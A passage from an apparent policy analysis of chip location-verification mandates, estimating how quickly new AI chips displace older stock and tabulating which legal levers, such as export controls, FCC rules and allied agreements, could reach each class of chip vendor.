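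The estimate of four years for a feature to spread may also be too cautious. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued and nobody retired a chip, chips sold in the latest year would provide 60 percent of all AI computing power, and those from the latest two years 84 percent. Chips sold before a mandate would provide less than 3 percent four years after it began. If growth slowed to 30 percent a year and stayed there, that share would eventually rise to about 35 percent.

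Even a small percentage can be a large number of chips. Nvidia's chief executive said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding sales to China. A mandate on new chips would not cover any of these, and someone who gathered 100,000 of them could still train a powerful model.

The table compares the conditions. "Law" means a government can already block or regulate that group's chips at that point, although no law in force yet requires a location check. "Extension" means a new law, rule or agreement could plausibly reach them, and "none" means such a measure would have little or no practical reach.

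| Vendor class | Export controls | Foundries and memory | US rule on use | FCC | Procurement | Software | Allied agreement | Chinese rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia and AMD | Law | Law | Extension | Extension | Extension | Extension | Extension | Law, for imports into China |
| In-house chips of US cloud companies | Law, if exported | Law, if exported | Extension | Extension | Extension | None | Extension | None |
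| Start-ups outside China | Law, in many cases | Law, in many cases | Extension | Extension | Extension | Extension | Extension | Extension |
| Chinese makers, chips used abroad | Law, but hard to enforce | None, if a Chinese foundry makes them | Extension | Extension | Law, for some makers | None | Extension | Extension |
| Chinese makers, chips used in China | None | None | None | None | None | None | None, unless China joins | Extension |
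| Installed stock | Law, if moved abroad | None | Extension | Extension | Extension | Extension | Extension | Extension, in China |
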